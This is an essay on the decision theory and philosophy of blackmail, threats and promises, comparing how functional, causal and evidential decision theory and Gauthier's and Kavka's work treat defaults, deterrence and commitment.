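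People also dispute defaults in less fanciful cases. When managers want to cut pay, the union may take the default to be the company's long-standing policy of decent pay, while the managers may take the default to be a profitable company in a declining industry. If two people trading food for water fail to agree, both will die, and it isn't clear that an outcome neither would ever allow can serve as a default.

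Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, hoped to define blackmail without a default but reported great trouble doing so. In the comments, Oscar Cunningham explains why by describing the baron's letters as a sale. Destroying them saves the baron and the countess 100 each, so they have 200 to divide. If he demands 10 for destroying them, he gets 110 and she gets 90. The seller and her buyer have 991 to divide, and her price would give her 891 and him 100, a far larger share for her than the baron's. Cunningham suggests that the baron seems worse because he is greedily trying to get more than he would from the obvious division, in which he destroys the letters and asks for nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise treats extortion and bargaining over gains from trade as having the same payoff structure, and considers other possible differences, such as the signals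 that giving in sends to others.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, thought Armstrong was overcomplicating the matter. He argued that the default is just the state of things before the negotiation, which is an objective fact. A case in Armstrong's *Semi open thread blackmail* tests this. A manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, so the buyer, who much prefers black, assumes the car will be black. If the manufacturer then asks for more money not to paint it green, is the default a black car or merely a car? Kennaway answered that both sides could reasonably presume black, and that the manufacturer was breaking the agreement. This is surely the right reading of the contract, but it relies on what the parties could reasonably expect, not just on the state of things before the demand.

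### Nesov's objection

Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises a deeper problem. By the time the countess has to decide, the baron has already made his demand, so the default in which he kept quiet is no longer possible. It is unclear why an outcome that can't happen should affect her choice. But if she considers only the outcomes still open to her, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good. Nesov's example is the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

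He hypothesises that "blackmail" is how it feels when our minds have concluded, by reasoning we don't understand, that we shouldn't cooperate, rather than a simple property of the decision problem. If so, "don't respond to blackmail" is poor advice for anyone designing an agent, because most of the difficulty is in deciding which demands are blackmail.

One commenter replied that the baron could have kept quiet, and might well have done so if the countess had convincingly committed never to pay. She wants to discourage threateners but attract traders. This gives an updateless agent a reason to care about the lost default, since it chooses its policy as if the baron had not yet decided whether to speak. But this reasoning only identifies demands that the hearer would like to discourage, and the robber would like to discourage the bank's announcement too.

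Nesov made the same point against Kennaway. Suppose a landslide is already heading for your uninsured house before a negotiation begins. Your situation is going to get worse anyway, and nobody would call that extortion. He asked how the landslide differs from an opponent whose way of making decisions was also in place before the negotiation.

### What if the hearer could not respond?

A reader of Nesov's post proposed finding the default by asking what the speaker would do if he didn't think the hearer could respond to incentives. If a child is drowning and a bystander demands $1,000 to save him, the default depends on who the bystander is. An ordinary person who thought the hearer couldn't respond would save the child anyway, so his demand is blackmail. A machine that cares only about paperclips would let the child drown, so its demand is an offer of trade.

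Yudkowsky uses much the same test in his comments on Armstrong's post. If publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, he wouldn't blackmail someone who ignored such demands. Yudkowsky therefore counts the demand as blackmail even when the blackmailer asks only for an evening's conversation. The lender passes this test, because it would repossess the house of a borrower who couldn't be persuaded to pay.

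The seller does not clearly pass. She would accept 500 from a machine that could offer nothing else, so she is holding out for 900 only because she expects the buyer to respond. Armstrong put an extreme version to Yudkowsky, in which someone owns a bauble that can save your civilisation and commits to refusing any price below 99.9% of the civilisation's value. Yudkowsky classed this as a problem of dividing the gains from trade, and said it might or might not turn out to be the same problem as blackmail in a finished theory.

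It is also unclear what a hearer who can't respond would do. According to another reply to the test, such a person might hand over $1,000 by default, and taking the money and saving the child would then look like the path of least effort. We therefore have to choose the hearer's default before we can use the test to find the speaker's.

### Preferences made to order

The reader who proposed this test saw that people could cheat it. If agents accept offers and ignore threats, a threatener gains by changing what it wants so that its threats look like offers. Suppose the baron could make himself enjoy the countess's disgrace so much that publishing was worth 5 to him instead of −100. He would then publish even if she couldn't respond. By Parfit's definition he would be giving her a warning, and she would do better to pay him 10 than to lose 100.

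The same reader suggested applying the test to the baron's change itself, which fails because he would not have changed himself if he hadn't expected her to respond to incentives. Mikhail Samin takes the same view in the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. A commenter had objected that Samin's agents would surely swerve for a boulder rolling towards their car, which would give other agents an incentive to make themselves like boulders. Samin answered that his agents swerve for natural boulders, but not for a boulder that someone created, or turned himself into, in order to make them swerve. They also pay their rent, because the landlord would evict them to get rent from someone else, and because they are sure that he didn't modify himself to make it look this way.

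A threatener could also send an employee who has no authority to negotiate, as some companies do with customer service staff. Another commenter argued that this changes nothing, because the agent to consider is whoever sent the employee and stands to gain.

Looking at an agent's history is a reasonable defence, but it requires a lot of information. A baron who was born cruel and one who made himself cruel now have the same preferences and make the same demand, yet the countess is supposed to pay only the first. Samin's agents are "sure" about their landlord, but it is hard to see how they could be sure about a stranger. If the countess wrongly decides that the baron made himself cruel, she refuses and he publishes the letters. If she wrongly decides that he was born cruel, she pays him and rewards the change he made to himself.

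Sometimes nobody has adopted the disguise on purpose. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a photographer who happens to catch an adulterous couple in the background of a picture and charges them a fee to suppress it. He may not have been looking for such couples. But if photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, the remaining photographers will be those who happen to work where such couples meet. Competition has then selected for people well placed to make the demand.

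### One side's deterrent is the other side's threat

Many people who want agents to ignore threats also want them to deter attacks. Critics object that a threat and a deterrent are the same act described by opposing sides. The bank considers its announcement a deterrent, but the robber can call it a threat to destroy something he would otherwise have.

The usual reply is that whether a demand is a threat depends on whether following through would leave the speaker worse off, and whether the speaker adopted the policy to influence the hearer. This explains why a borrower should take the lender seriously, and why the countess might refuse the baron. But the bank's policy still counts as a threat, because burning the money costs the bank 20 and it adopted the policy solely to influence robbers. Samin accepts a similar conclusion about criminal punishment. He thinks it makes sense to jail people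 to stop them committing more crimes, but that threatening punishment only to deter would not work on smarter agents.

A commenter objected that a state has an interest in punishing one offender because this discourages others. Likewise, the bank has a selfish reason to burn the money if doing so once would save it more than 20 in future robberies, and its announcement then becomes a warning. But a baron with several former lovers can make the same calculation, so reputation can turn his demand into a warning too. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes extortion as effective and hard to resist when one extorter faces a large audience of potential victims.

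What a demand asks for doesn't seem to be enough to tell a deterrent from other threats. *Credible commitments*, a set of teaching notes, distinguishes deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat can be passive, because the speaker sets it up and waits. The bank fits this description, since it asks the robber only to stay away. But a gangster who tells a baker not to open a shop on his street also asks him only to stay away, and we wouldn't want the baker to treat the gangster like the bank.

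The philosophy of criminal law has an answer that decision theory lacks. Mitchell Berman starts from the rule that people may ordinarily threaten to do what they are permitted to do, which he calls bargaining, but not what they are forbidden to do, which he calls extortion. The lender and the seller are bargaining, as is the bank if it is entitled to burn its own money, while the gangster is extorting. Berman reserves "blackmail" for the unusual cases in which it is wrong to threaten a permissible act, and the baron's letters may well be one. He names nuclear deterrence as the main exception in the other direction, where it might be permissible to threaten a wrongful act.

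This sorts the cases much as most people would, but only by using a list of what each party is entitled to do. Agents with different values and no common law would need another way to settle that list, perhaps by agreeing on bargaining rules that fix a baseline. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes how the two sides in the Cuban missile crisis assumed different defaults. The Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and almost nothing either side demanded could count as extortion compared with that.

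## What do these theories advise the target of a threat, and what the threatener?

Yudkowsky and Soares test FDT on a threat called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Starting the program sends the agent a letter, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay. Her predictions are always right. The agent has just received the letter.

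Publication would hurt both the blackmailer and her target, and she would never start the program for its own sake, so her demand would count as a threat by most tests. She also can't be bluffing, because the program leaves her no way to drop the matter if her target refuses. The baron in Yudkowsky's model could still drop it after the countess refused.

### The target's calculation

A CDT agent who reads the letter reasons that the program is already running and that it cannot change that now. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. An EDT agent also pays, for much the same reason.

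An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of her decision function given the input "a letter has arrived". The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same function. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and leaves the program alone, and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, the letter never comes, so she never has to act on this policy.

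A blackmailer who predicts well will write only to agents who would pay. Suppose she knows 500 CDT agents and 500 FDT agents. She sends letters only to the CDT agents, who pay her $500,000 in total. A CDT agent could foresee this and would buy a binding commitment to refuse, provided it took effect before she made her prediction.

FDT agents decide whether to pay a predictor who asks for money by considering which facts depend on their decision. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to ask her for $1,000. He writes only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because their decision doesn't affect whether there are termites. In mechanical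 blackmail, the harm does depend on the target's policy, and only the FDT agent takes this into account.

### The blackmailer's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares don't work out what an FDT agent should do if she owns the program instead of receiving the letter. She can find an answer by the same method, asking what would follow from each output of her own decision function.

- If the target is a CDT agent, starting the program brings in $1,000 and leaving it alone brings in nothing. She starts it.
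- If the target would refuse whatever happened, starting the program costs her $1,000,000 and leaving it alone costs nothing. She leaves it alone.

A CDT blackmailer reaches the same two answers, because starting the program causes the payment. The theories disagree if there is no program and the blackmailer has to publish by hand after a refusal. A CDT blackmailer would then lose $1,000,000 by publishing and nothing by keeping quiet, so she would keep quiet, and a target who could predict this would ignore her. An FDT blackmailer compares policies. If her target can predict her and will make the best reply, a policy of publishing after a refusal earns her $1,000 and a policy of keeping quiet earns nothing. She therefore adopts the policy of publishing, and would publish if the target refused.

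FDT therefore spares the blackmailer the need to build a machine, just as it spares the target the need to bind herself in advance.

### Two equilibria

The table sets two policies for the blackmailer against two for the target, with the blackmailer's payoff first.

| Blackmailer's policy | Target pays if threatened | Target refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten, and carry it out if refused | 1,000, −1,000 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
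| Never threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call a pair of policies a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only her own. In one equilibrium, the blackmailer threatens and the target pays. The blackmailer would lose $1,000 by giving up threats, and the target would lose a further $999,000 by refusing. In another, the blackmailer never threatens and the target would refuse if threatened. The blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by starting to threaten this target, and the target can't do better because she already loses nothing.

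Each player's best policy depends on the other's. Threatening is best against a target who pays and worst against one who refuses. Refusing is disastrous against a blackmailer who threatens regardless. Telling both players to maximise their own payoffs doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, because both already do so in every equilibrium. They prefer different equilibria, as the drivers do in Chicken.

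The second equilibrium is more fragile. If nobody ever threatens the target, being disposed to refuse earns her no more than being disposed to pay. But if there is any chance that a threat will arrive regardless of her policy, paying does better. Game theorists say that paying "weakly dominates" refusing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better.

In standard game theory, the winner is found by working backwards from the last move, and in both versions of blackmail it is the player who has no choice left by then. In mechanical blackmail, the target moves last and does better by paying, so the blackmailer can safely start the program. If the blackmailer has to publish by hand, she moves last and does better by keeping quiet, so the target can safely refuse.

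Updateless agents reason differently. According to *The game theory of blackmail*, a LessWrong post, any game between two of them amounts to each choosing a complete policy at the same time, so the order of moves no longer favours either side. The post accepts that a blackmailer's threat may not be credible in the game theorist's sense, because she would rather not carry it out, but says she can still commit to it.

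### Who adapts to whom

Yudkowsky and Soares's setup of the problem determines which of the two equilibria results. Their blackmailer starts the program if and only if she predicts that the target will pay. Because she adapts to the target, the target can in effect choose between the equilibria, and chooses the one without a threat.

In Yudkowsky's model of the baron and the countess, by contrast, the threat succeeds. *The Blackmail Equation* represents them as short programs that can read each other's code. The countess's program runs the baron's until it finds his tactic, then takes that tactic as given, so she pays him. If her program instead returns "refuse" without looking at the baron's, his best tactics are the two in which he keeps quiet if she doesn't pay, even though the payoffs are the same.

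A commenter who had been at the workshop where Yudkowsky presented the model pointed out that it shows only that a countess designed in a particular way will give in to blackmail, not that every countess must. In Armstrong's own example of a way out, the countess's brother, an archduke, announces that he will shoot the baron if he blackmails her. The baron has to take this tactic as given, so he keeps quiet. A second threat, made by someone better placed than the baron, protects the countess.

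Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that chooses whole policies, but they set it aside because, as far as they can tell, it makes a difference only in problems with several agents. Mechanical blackmail has two agents, but only one chooses a policy. If the blackmailer could choose hers too, she would have reason to drop the rule Yudkowsky and Soares gave her.

Suppose the blackmailer starts the program whatever she predicts, and an FDT target knows this. The letter's arrival then doesn't depend on the target's decision function. Refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so the target pays by the paper's method. The blackmailer gains by ignoring her prediction, as long as the target keeps adapting to her policy.

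A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* tried to close this gap by proposing that the countess pay only blackmailers who would have threatened even someone certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. Another commenter objected that she would then pay any ordinary blackmailer. The first replied that ordinary blackmailers don't bother threatening people they know will refuse. The policy is coherent, but to follow it the countess must know whether someone deliberately made the blackmailer that way, and she could hardly learn that from a letter.

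### When the prediction may be wrong

A target who refuses is relying on the blackmailer to recognise that she would. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009, or 0.09%. The FDT agent compares two averages:

- Pay: she always receives the letter and loses $1,000.
- Refuse: she receives the letter 0.09% of the time and loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900.

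She still refuses when she has the letter in her hand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This must be a slip, because refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100, since the two policies cost the same at 0.1%.

In general, if payers always receive the threat, refusing is better as long as

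chance that a refuser is threatened < demand ÷ target's loss if the threat is carried out.

The blackmailer also has a threshold. If she thinks the target will pay with probability q, her expected gain from threatening is q × demand − (1 − q) × her own loss. With a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000, this is positive only when q is above about 99.9%.

The next table applies both tests to three cases. In the last, from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher threatens to release a computer virus unless an artificial agent that trades on the stock market pays him $100 million. The virus would cost each of them $150 million.

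| Case | Demand | Loss to each side | Refuse if refusers are threatened less than | Threaten if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% of the time | 99.9% |
| Baron and countess | 10 | 100 | 10% of the time | 90.9% |
| Researcher and trading agent | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% of the time | 60% |

Both sides have more room for error as the demand grows relative to the damage. It can make sense for the trading agent to refuse even a careless predictor, but it can also make sense for the researcher to threaten when he is far from sure of being paid. Accuracy matters a great deal to both, but it doesn't consistently favour either.

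A blackmailer can take advantage of the target's threshold. With an error rate of 0.09%, she can lower her demand to $899, and an FDT agent who expects to lose $900 by refusing will pay it. Or she can keep the demand at $1,000 and threaten something that would cost the target more than about $1.11 million. She could also profit from a reputation for carelessness. If targets believe she threatens 0.11% of refusers by mistake, they all pay, and she never suffers for her mistakes because nobody refuses.

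A threat is riskier for the threatener if carrying it out would hurt him more. *The Blackmail Equation* points out that the baron could threaten to reveal the affair, sell his children into slavery and burn down his palace. None of this would matter if the countess were certain to pay. But if his loss from carrying out the threat rose from 100 to 10,000, he would need to be 99.9% sure that she would pay, instead of 91%.

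These thresholds also affect a well-known objection to FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying $1, just once, to an extremely reliable but not infallible blackmailer. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, as FDT supposedly requires. But if we value ruin at $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatened fewer than one refuser in a million. Otherwise she would pay the dollar, as Schwarz thinks she should. The theories still give different advice if the predictor is better or the demand is larger.

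Refusing to pay can be the better policy for the target even when it costs the two parties more in total. At the paper's error rate of 0.09%, refusing saves the target $100 on average. But 0.09% of the time both parties lose $1,000,000, an expected joint loss of $1,800, whereas a payment only moves $1,000 from one to the other. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, the target's refusal is "winning", and so is the blackmailer's threat against anyone who pays.

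### How many targets refuse

The calculation for an imperfect predictor treats the blackmailer's error rate as fixed. A blackmailer who wants to make money will also consider whether blackmail is worthwhile, which depends on how many of her potential targets refuse.

Suppose the blackmailer again faces 500 CDT agents and 500 FDT agents, and that she always recognises a payer but mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. The CDT agents pay her $500,000. On average she also sends 0.45 letters to refusers, which costs her $450,000 and costs them the same amount. Overall, she gains $50,000 and her targets lose $950,000.

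If the blackmailer's error rate is 0.11%, her mistakes cost her $550,000 and she loses $50,000 overall, so she does better to give up blackmail entirely. Refusing then costs the FDT agents nothing. An FDT agent who treated the error rate as fixed would have paid, because refusing would cost $1,100 on average and paying would cost $1,000. The 500 FDT agents can do better by recognising that they share a decision function and that their joint refusal will make the blackmailer stop. A single refuser among 999 payers would not stop her, because she expects to collect $999,000 and lose only $1,100 on the refuser. In that case, the refuser would be better off paying.

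Refusers have the most influence over a blackmailer who can't predict individuals at all and must threaten everyone or no one. One refusal costs her as much as she earns from a thousand payments, so she loses money if slightly more than 0.1% of targets refuse. She then does better to threaten no one, which also protects those who would have paid. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, slightly more than 40% would have to refuse. If carrying out the threat costs her nothing, she won't lose money however many targets refuse.

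Few individuals will want to be one of those refusers. An agent whose refusal won't change whether threats are deterred gets the same protection if she plans to pay, without the risk of losing $1,000,000. FDT helps only if enough targets make the decision the same way and know that they do.

### Deterring blackmail without FDT

A CDT agent can become a refuser if it acts early enough. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines an agent who can lower the value it places on any outcome but can never raise it. The agent might build a robot that hurts it painfully whenever it gives in to blackmail. In mechanical blackmail, a punishment as bad as losing more than $999,000 would make paying worse than refusing. A blackmailer who can predict this will leave the agent alone.

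When a letter arrives, the agent would like to remove the punishment for paying, but it can't, because it has no power to raise the value of an outcome. It could make itself pay by adding a punishment for refusing, but this would leave it no better off. Pruss concludes that even a perfectly rational agent can have good reason to arrange its own punishment. A blackmailer with the same power could make a threat believable by arranging to be punished if she backs down, so either side can benefit from this power if it can use it before the other has decided.

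Schwarz suggests giving a CDT agent a vengeful motive from the start, so that it would rather bring the blackmailer down with it than submit. Such an agent has no reason to pay, and it receives few threats for the same reason an FDT agent does. He grants that agents known to follow FDT are less likely to face blackmail, but he doesn't think we need a new decision theory to get that benefit.

In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case, the researcher has obtained a copy of the trading agent's original code and will use it to predict whether the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse payment, since it can't causally affect a prediction made from a copy he already has. If it is sure that the virus is coming, becoming a refuser would only increase its loss from $100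 million to $150 million, so it might even pay $49 million to avoid the change.

To solve this, an agent that chooses among whole policies must also treat itself and the researcher's copy as running the same algorithm, as UDT and FDT do, rather than treat the prediction as causally separate. Such an agent changes itself to refuse. The researcher foresees this from the original code and doesn't release the virus.

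### Advice to both sides

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT favours the target, because blackmailers have a reason to exploit agents who follow CDT or EDT, while FDT agents avoid giving them one. This is correct when the blackmailer predicts the target's response and acts on that prediction, and the advantage can be large. Someone with 1,000 such potential blackmailers would lose $1,000,000 if she paid them all and nothing if she were known to refuse.

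Critics can apply the same calculation to the blackmailer. If 500 CDT agents will pay, an FDT agent who owns the program and cares only about her own money should start it 500 times, exploiting the weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares identify in CDT. She may decline because she cares about her victims, but her values would then be protecting them, rather than her decision theory.

Defenders can reply that nobody would make threats if every target refused. But an FDT agent refuses only when she expects refusing to leave her better off, and she generally can't control whether other targets refuse. When two FDT agents face each other, each wants the other to adapt, and the theory doesn't yet determine which of them will.

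Commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed over whether anyone yet knows how to build an agent that accepts offers and ignores threats. One said that only a countess with a defective decision algorithm could be blackmailed by the baron. Someone answered that nobody yet knew how to build an algorithm that reliably told offers from threats, so the defective ones must include "everything we are capable of designing today". A defender of the rule of accepting offers and ignoring threats replied that it already works for rational agents who know everything about each other, but admitted not knowing how to extend it to agents who are uncertain.

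## Can it be rational to keep promises but not to carry out threats?

An FDT agent who promises to pay for a lift will pay, and one who adopts a policy of publishing letters will publish them. Each follows the policy that looked best beforehand, even though breaking it would now leave her better off. A theory that told agents to keep promises but not to carry out threats would be more comfortable. The philosopher David Gauthier worked on this problem well before TDT existed. He defended both kinds of commitment in 1984, but withdrew much of his defence of threats in 1994.

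### The paradox of deterrence

Philosophers met the problem in nuclear strategy. A government may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but once the attack has come, retaliating would just kill more people. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called such cases Special Deterrent Situations. His later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), lists four conditions:

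- The agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- The intention would very likely work.
- So much is at stake that a rational utilitarian would favour having the intention.
- If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry the intention out.

Another philosopher, Duncan MacIntosh (2013), imagines a simple version in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. A leader wants as little harm as possible to anyone. The enemy can see the leader's character, so bluffing won't work. The two sides will never deal with each other again, so retaliation can't deter later attacks.

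Suppose the leader values peace at 0, an attack without retaliation at −100, and an attack with retaliation at −150. Suppose also that the enemy will attack with probability 50% if she doesn't intend to retaliate, and 5% if she does. Intending to retaliate is then worth 0.05 × −150 = −7.5 on average, and not intending to is worth 0.5 × −100 = −50, so she should form the intention. But if the attack comes, retaliating gets her −150 and holding back gets her −100, so she should hold back. If she knows this in advance, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to retaliate.

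Gauthier's 1984 article, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, resolves the conflict in favour of the intention. As MacIntosh summarises it, an intention is rational if adopting it maximises the agent's expected utility, and an act is rational if intending it was worthwhile. On this view, the leader should retaliate, and someone who gained by sincerely promising to return a favour should return it.

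David Lewis disagreed. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can consistently call one rational and the other irrational. The leader should form the intention, but doing so may cause her to retaliate, which she shouldn't do. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) places Kavka with Lewis on this point but sides with Gauthier, holding that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

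Nobody in this dispute thought the paradox covered every case of deterrence. It disappears if a bluff would work, or if retaliation would do some good. Kavka expected few real examples, though he thought the nuclear balance might be one. Lewis thought the paradox was good fun for philosophers but irrelevant to the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

### Two farmers

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready a week later. Each would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help him next week only if she expects him to help her in return.

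Once she has helped him, returning the favour would only make him worse off. He is selling his farm and moving to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation, and he doesn't care about her. He is also a poor liar, and she is a good judge of sincerity. If he decides only by the consequences of each act, he won't help her. She can work this out, so both harvest alone. The hitchhiker in the desert has the same problem.

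Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, counting the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends. A farmer who deliberates in a way that leads him to return favours can sincerely promise to do so, which gets him help with his harvest. Returning the favour is then rational, because a rational way of deliberating recommends it. Gauthier thinks it is better to change the theory in this way than to ask the farmer to outwit his own rationality by getting himself to believe, falsely, that returning help is rational.

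### Which commitments should an agent keep?

It can't be rational to keep every promise. Someone might sincerely promise to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the friend would hardly mind, Gauthier thinks she should break the promise.

A buyer who held instead that a promise binds only if it was rational to make it would lose purchases worth making. Suppose he offers $100 for something that is worth more than that to him, but that the seller would have sold for $50. It wasn't rational to offer so much, so under this rule he could take the goods and refuse to pay. A seller who knew that he followed the rule would be foolish to deal with him.

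Gauthier's solution is to compare keeping the commitment with having made none. When the time comes to act, the agent goes through these steps:

1. She checks whether an earlier commitment rules out any of her present options.
2. If it does, she finds the best option that keeps the commitment and estimates how well her life would go.
3. She estimates how well her life would have gone if she had made no such commitment.
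4. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, she keeps it. If not, the commitment was foolish, and she does whatever is best for her now.

The buyer has to pay if the goods are worth at least $100 to him, because he does no worse by paying than if he had never made an offer. The woman with the interview stays at home. She might still go if breaking her promise would seriously damage her reputation, but only because going would then be the best thing for her to do.

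### Applying the test

The farmer should return his neighbour's help, because helping each other harvest leaves him better off than harvesting alone, as he would have done if he had promised nothing. He would be even better off if he took her help and gave none, but that comparison isn't part of the test.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a stranger case. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money even if you don't drink. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or paying a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

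By tomorrow afternoon, drinking will bring you only a day of pain. You know this tonight, so Kavka concludes that you can't intend to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. You are better off with the million and a day's illness than with neither, so the commitment passes his test. He points out that most people would accept being strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth if this convinced the billionaire. Deciding to drink gets you the same million without the uncomfortable night. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects this argument because it doesn't rule out that forming the intention is rational but drinking is still irrational.

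Another of Gauthier's stories shows how threats differ. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The one who lives farther along decides to stop contributing, because she expects her neighbour to maintain his part of it anyway. He threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if she stops, but she stops all the same. Had he made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it by carrying out the threat. His threat was therefore foolish, and he should go on maintaining the lane.

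The farmer has to keep his promise about the harvest only after the promise has got him the help he wanted, but he has to carry out his threat about the lane only after the threat has failed. Carrying out a threat normally leaves the threatener worse off than if he had given way at the start, so it normally fails the test.

The same goes for nuclear retaliation. The table uses the illustrative numbers from the deterrence example.

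| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result of having made none | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | A shared harvest | A harvest alone | Keep it |
| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | No money and no illness | Keep it |
| Retaliate after an attack | −150 | −100 at worst | Drop it |

An agent who knows that she won't carry out a threat can't sincerely make it. Gauthier admits that, on this account, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

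### A useful promise that fails

The test also blocks some promises that would benefit both sides. In an example of Gauthier's, chance determines whether it is worthwhile for a farmer to return his neighbour's help. If she doesn't help, he gets 5 and she gets 9. If they help each other, she gets 10, and he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If she helps and he doesn't, he gets 10 and she gets 0.

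To the farmer, a firm promise to return his neighbour's help is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0, when he would have had 5 if he hadn't made it. Under the test, he should break the promise in that case, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. This isn't enough for his neighbour, who would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping him and can get 9 by staying at home. He ends up with 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and she ends up with 9 instead of 10.

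The obvious fix is to tell the farmer to keep any promise that was a good bet when he made it. This was Gauthier's earlier view, but the same rule would require agents to carry out any threat that was a good bet when they made it. Gauthier now objects that an agent whose threat has failed has since learned that making it was a mistake. If she carries it out anyway, she disregards what she has learned.

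### Policies let some threats back in

Gauthier recovers part of what he has given up by applying the test to policies. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating this time may cost more than it brings in, even allowing for the firm's reputation. But the firm should compare its position with what it would have been without the policy, rather than without this one threat. It should retaliate if the policy has gained more than this retaliation costs, or if it can expect the policy to do so.

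The farmer's risky promise can be justified as a policy in the same way. If he faces the same gamble every year and is lucky for four years, he collects 32. Keeping his promise in an unlucky fifth year adds nothing, but 32 is still more than the 25 he would have got from five years without help.

They also justify blackmail on a large enough scale. Suppose a blackmailer must publish by hand, earns $1,000 from each target who pays, and loses $1,000,000 if she publishes. If 500 targets have paid and one refuses, publishing would leave her $500,000 worse off than if she had never taken up blackmail, so she should drop the threat unless she expects future payments to make up the difference. If 1,500 have paid, she would still be $500,000 ahead after publishing, so by this test she should publish.

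Gauthier still rules out threats he calls apocalyptic, which would bring utter disaster on the person who made them if carried out. The benefits of a policy of making such threats could never make up for that disaster, so a rational agent can't sincerely make one, however unlikely it is to fail. This excludes a threat of all-out nuclear war but not a threat of a price war.

He therefore acknowledges that his revised theory doesn't forbid threats in general. He suggests that a policy of making threats may be beneficial only where some people are less than fully rational, because the rational response might be a policy of resisting threats. If everyone were rational, threats might never benefit the people who make them, which would perhaps distinguish threats from promises. He doesn't take this further, so his theory, like FDT, doesn't settle whether the target or the threatener should back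 down.

### MacIntosh's objections

MacIntosh argues that the 1994 test doesn't separate promises from threats. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, your partner might offer to make it 80% likely that he cooperates first, provided you make it certain that you will cooperate second. With the payoffs used earlier, accepting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 to you, compared with 1 if you both defect. But if he defects, keeping your word gets you 0, less than the 1 you would have had with no deal. Your promise therefore has the structure of a threat, since you may have to carry it out after it has failed to get you what you wanted.

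This objection is correct, and Gauthier had already accepted the same consequence in his example of the unlucky farmer. The test separates commitments that have to be carried out after things have gone well from those that may have to be carried out after things have gone badly. The second group includes most threats, but also any promise made to an unreliable partner.

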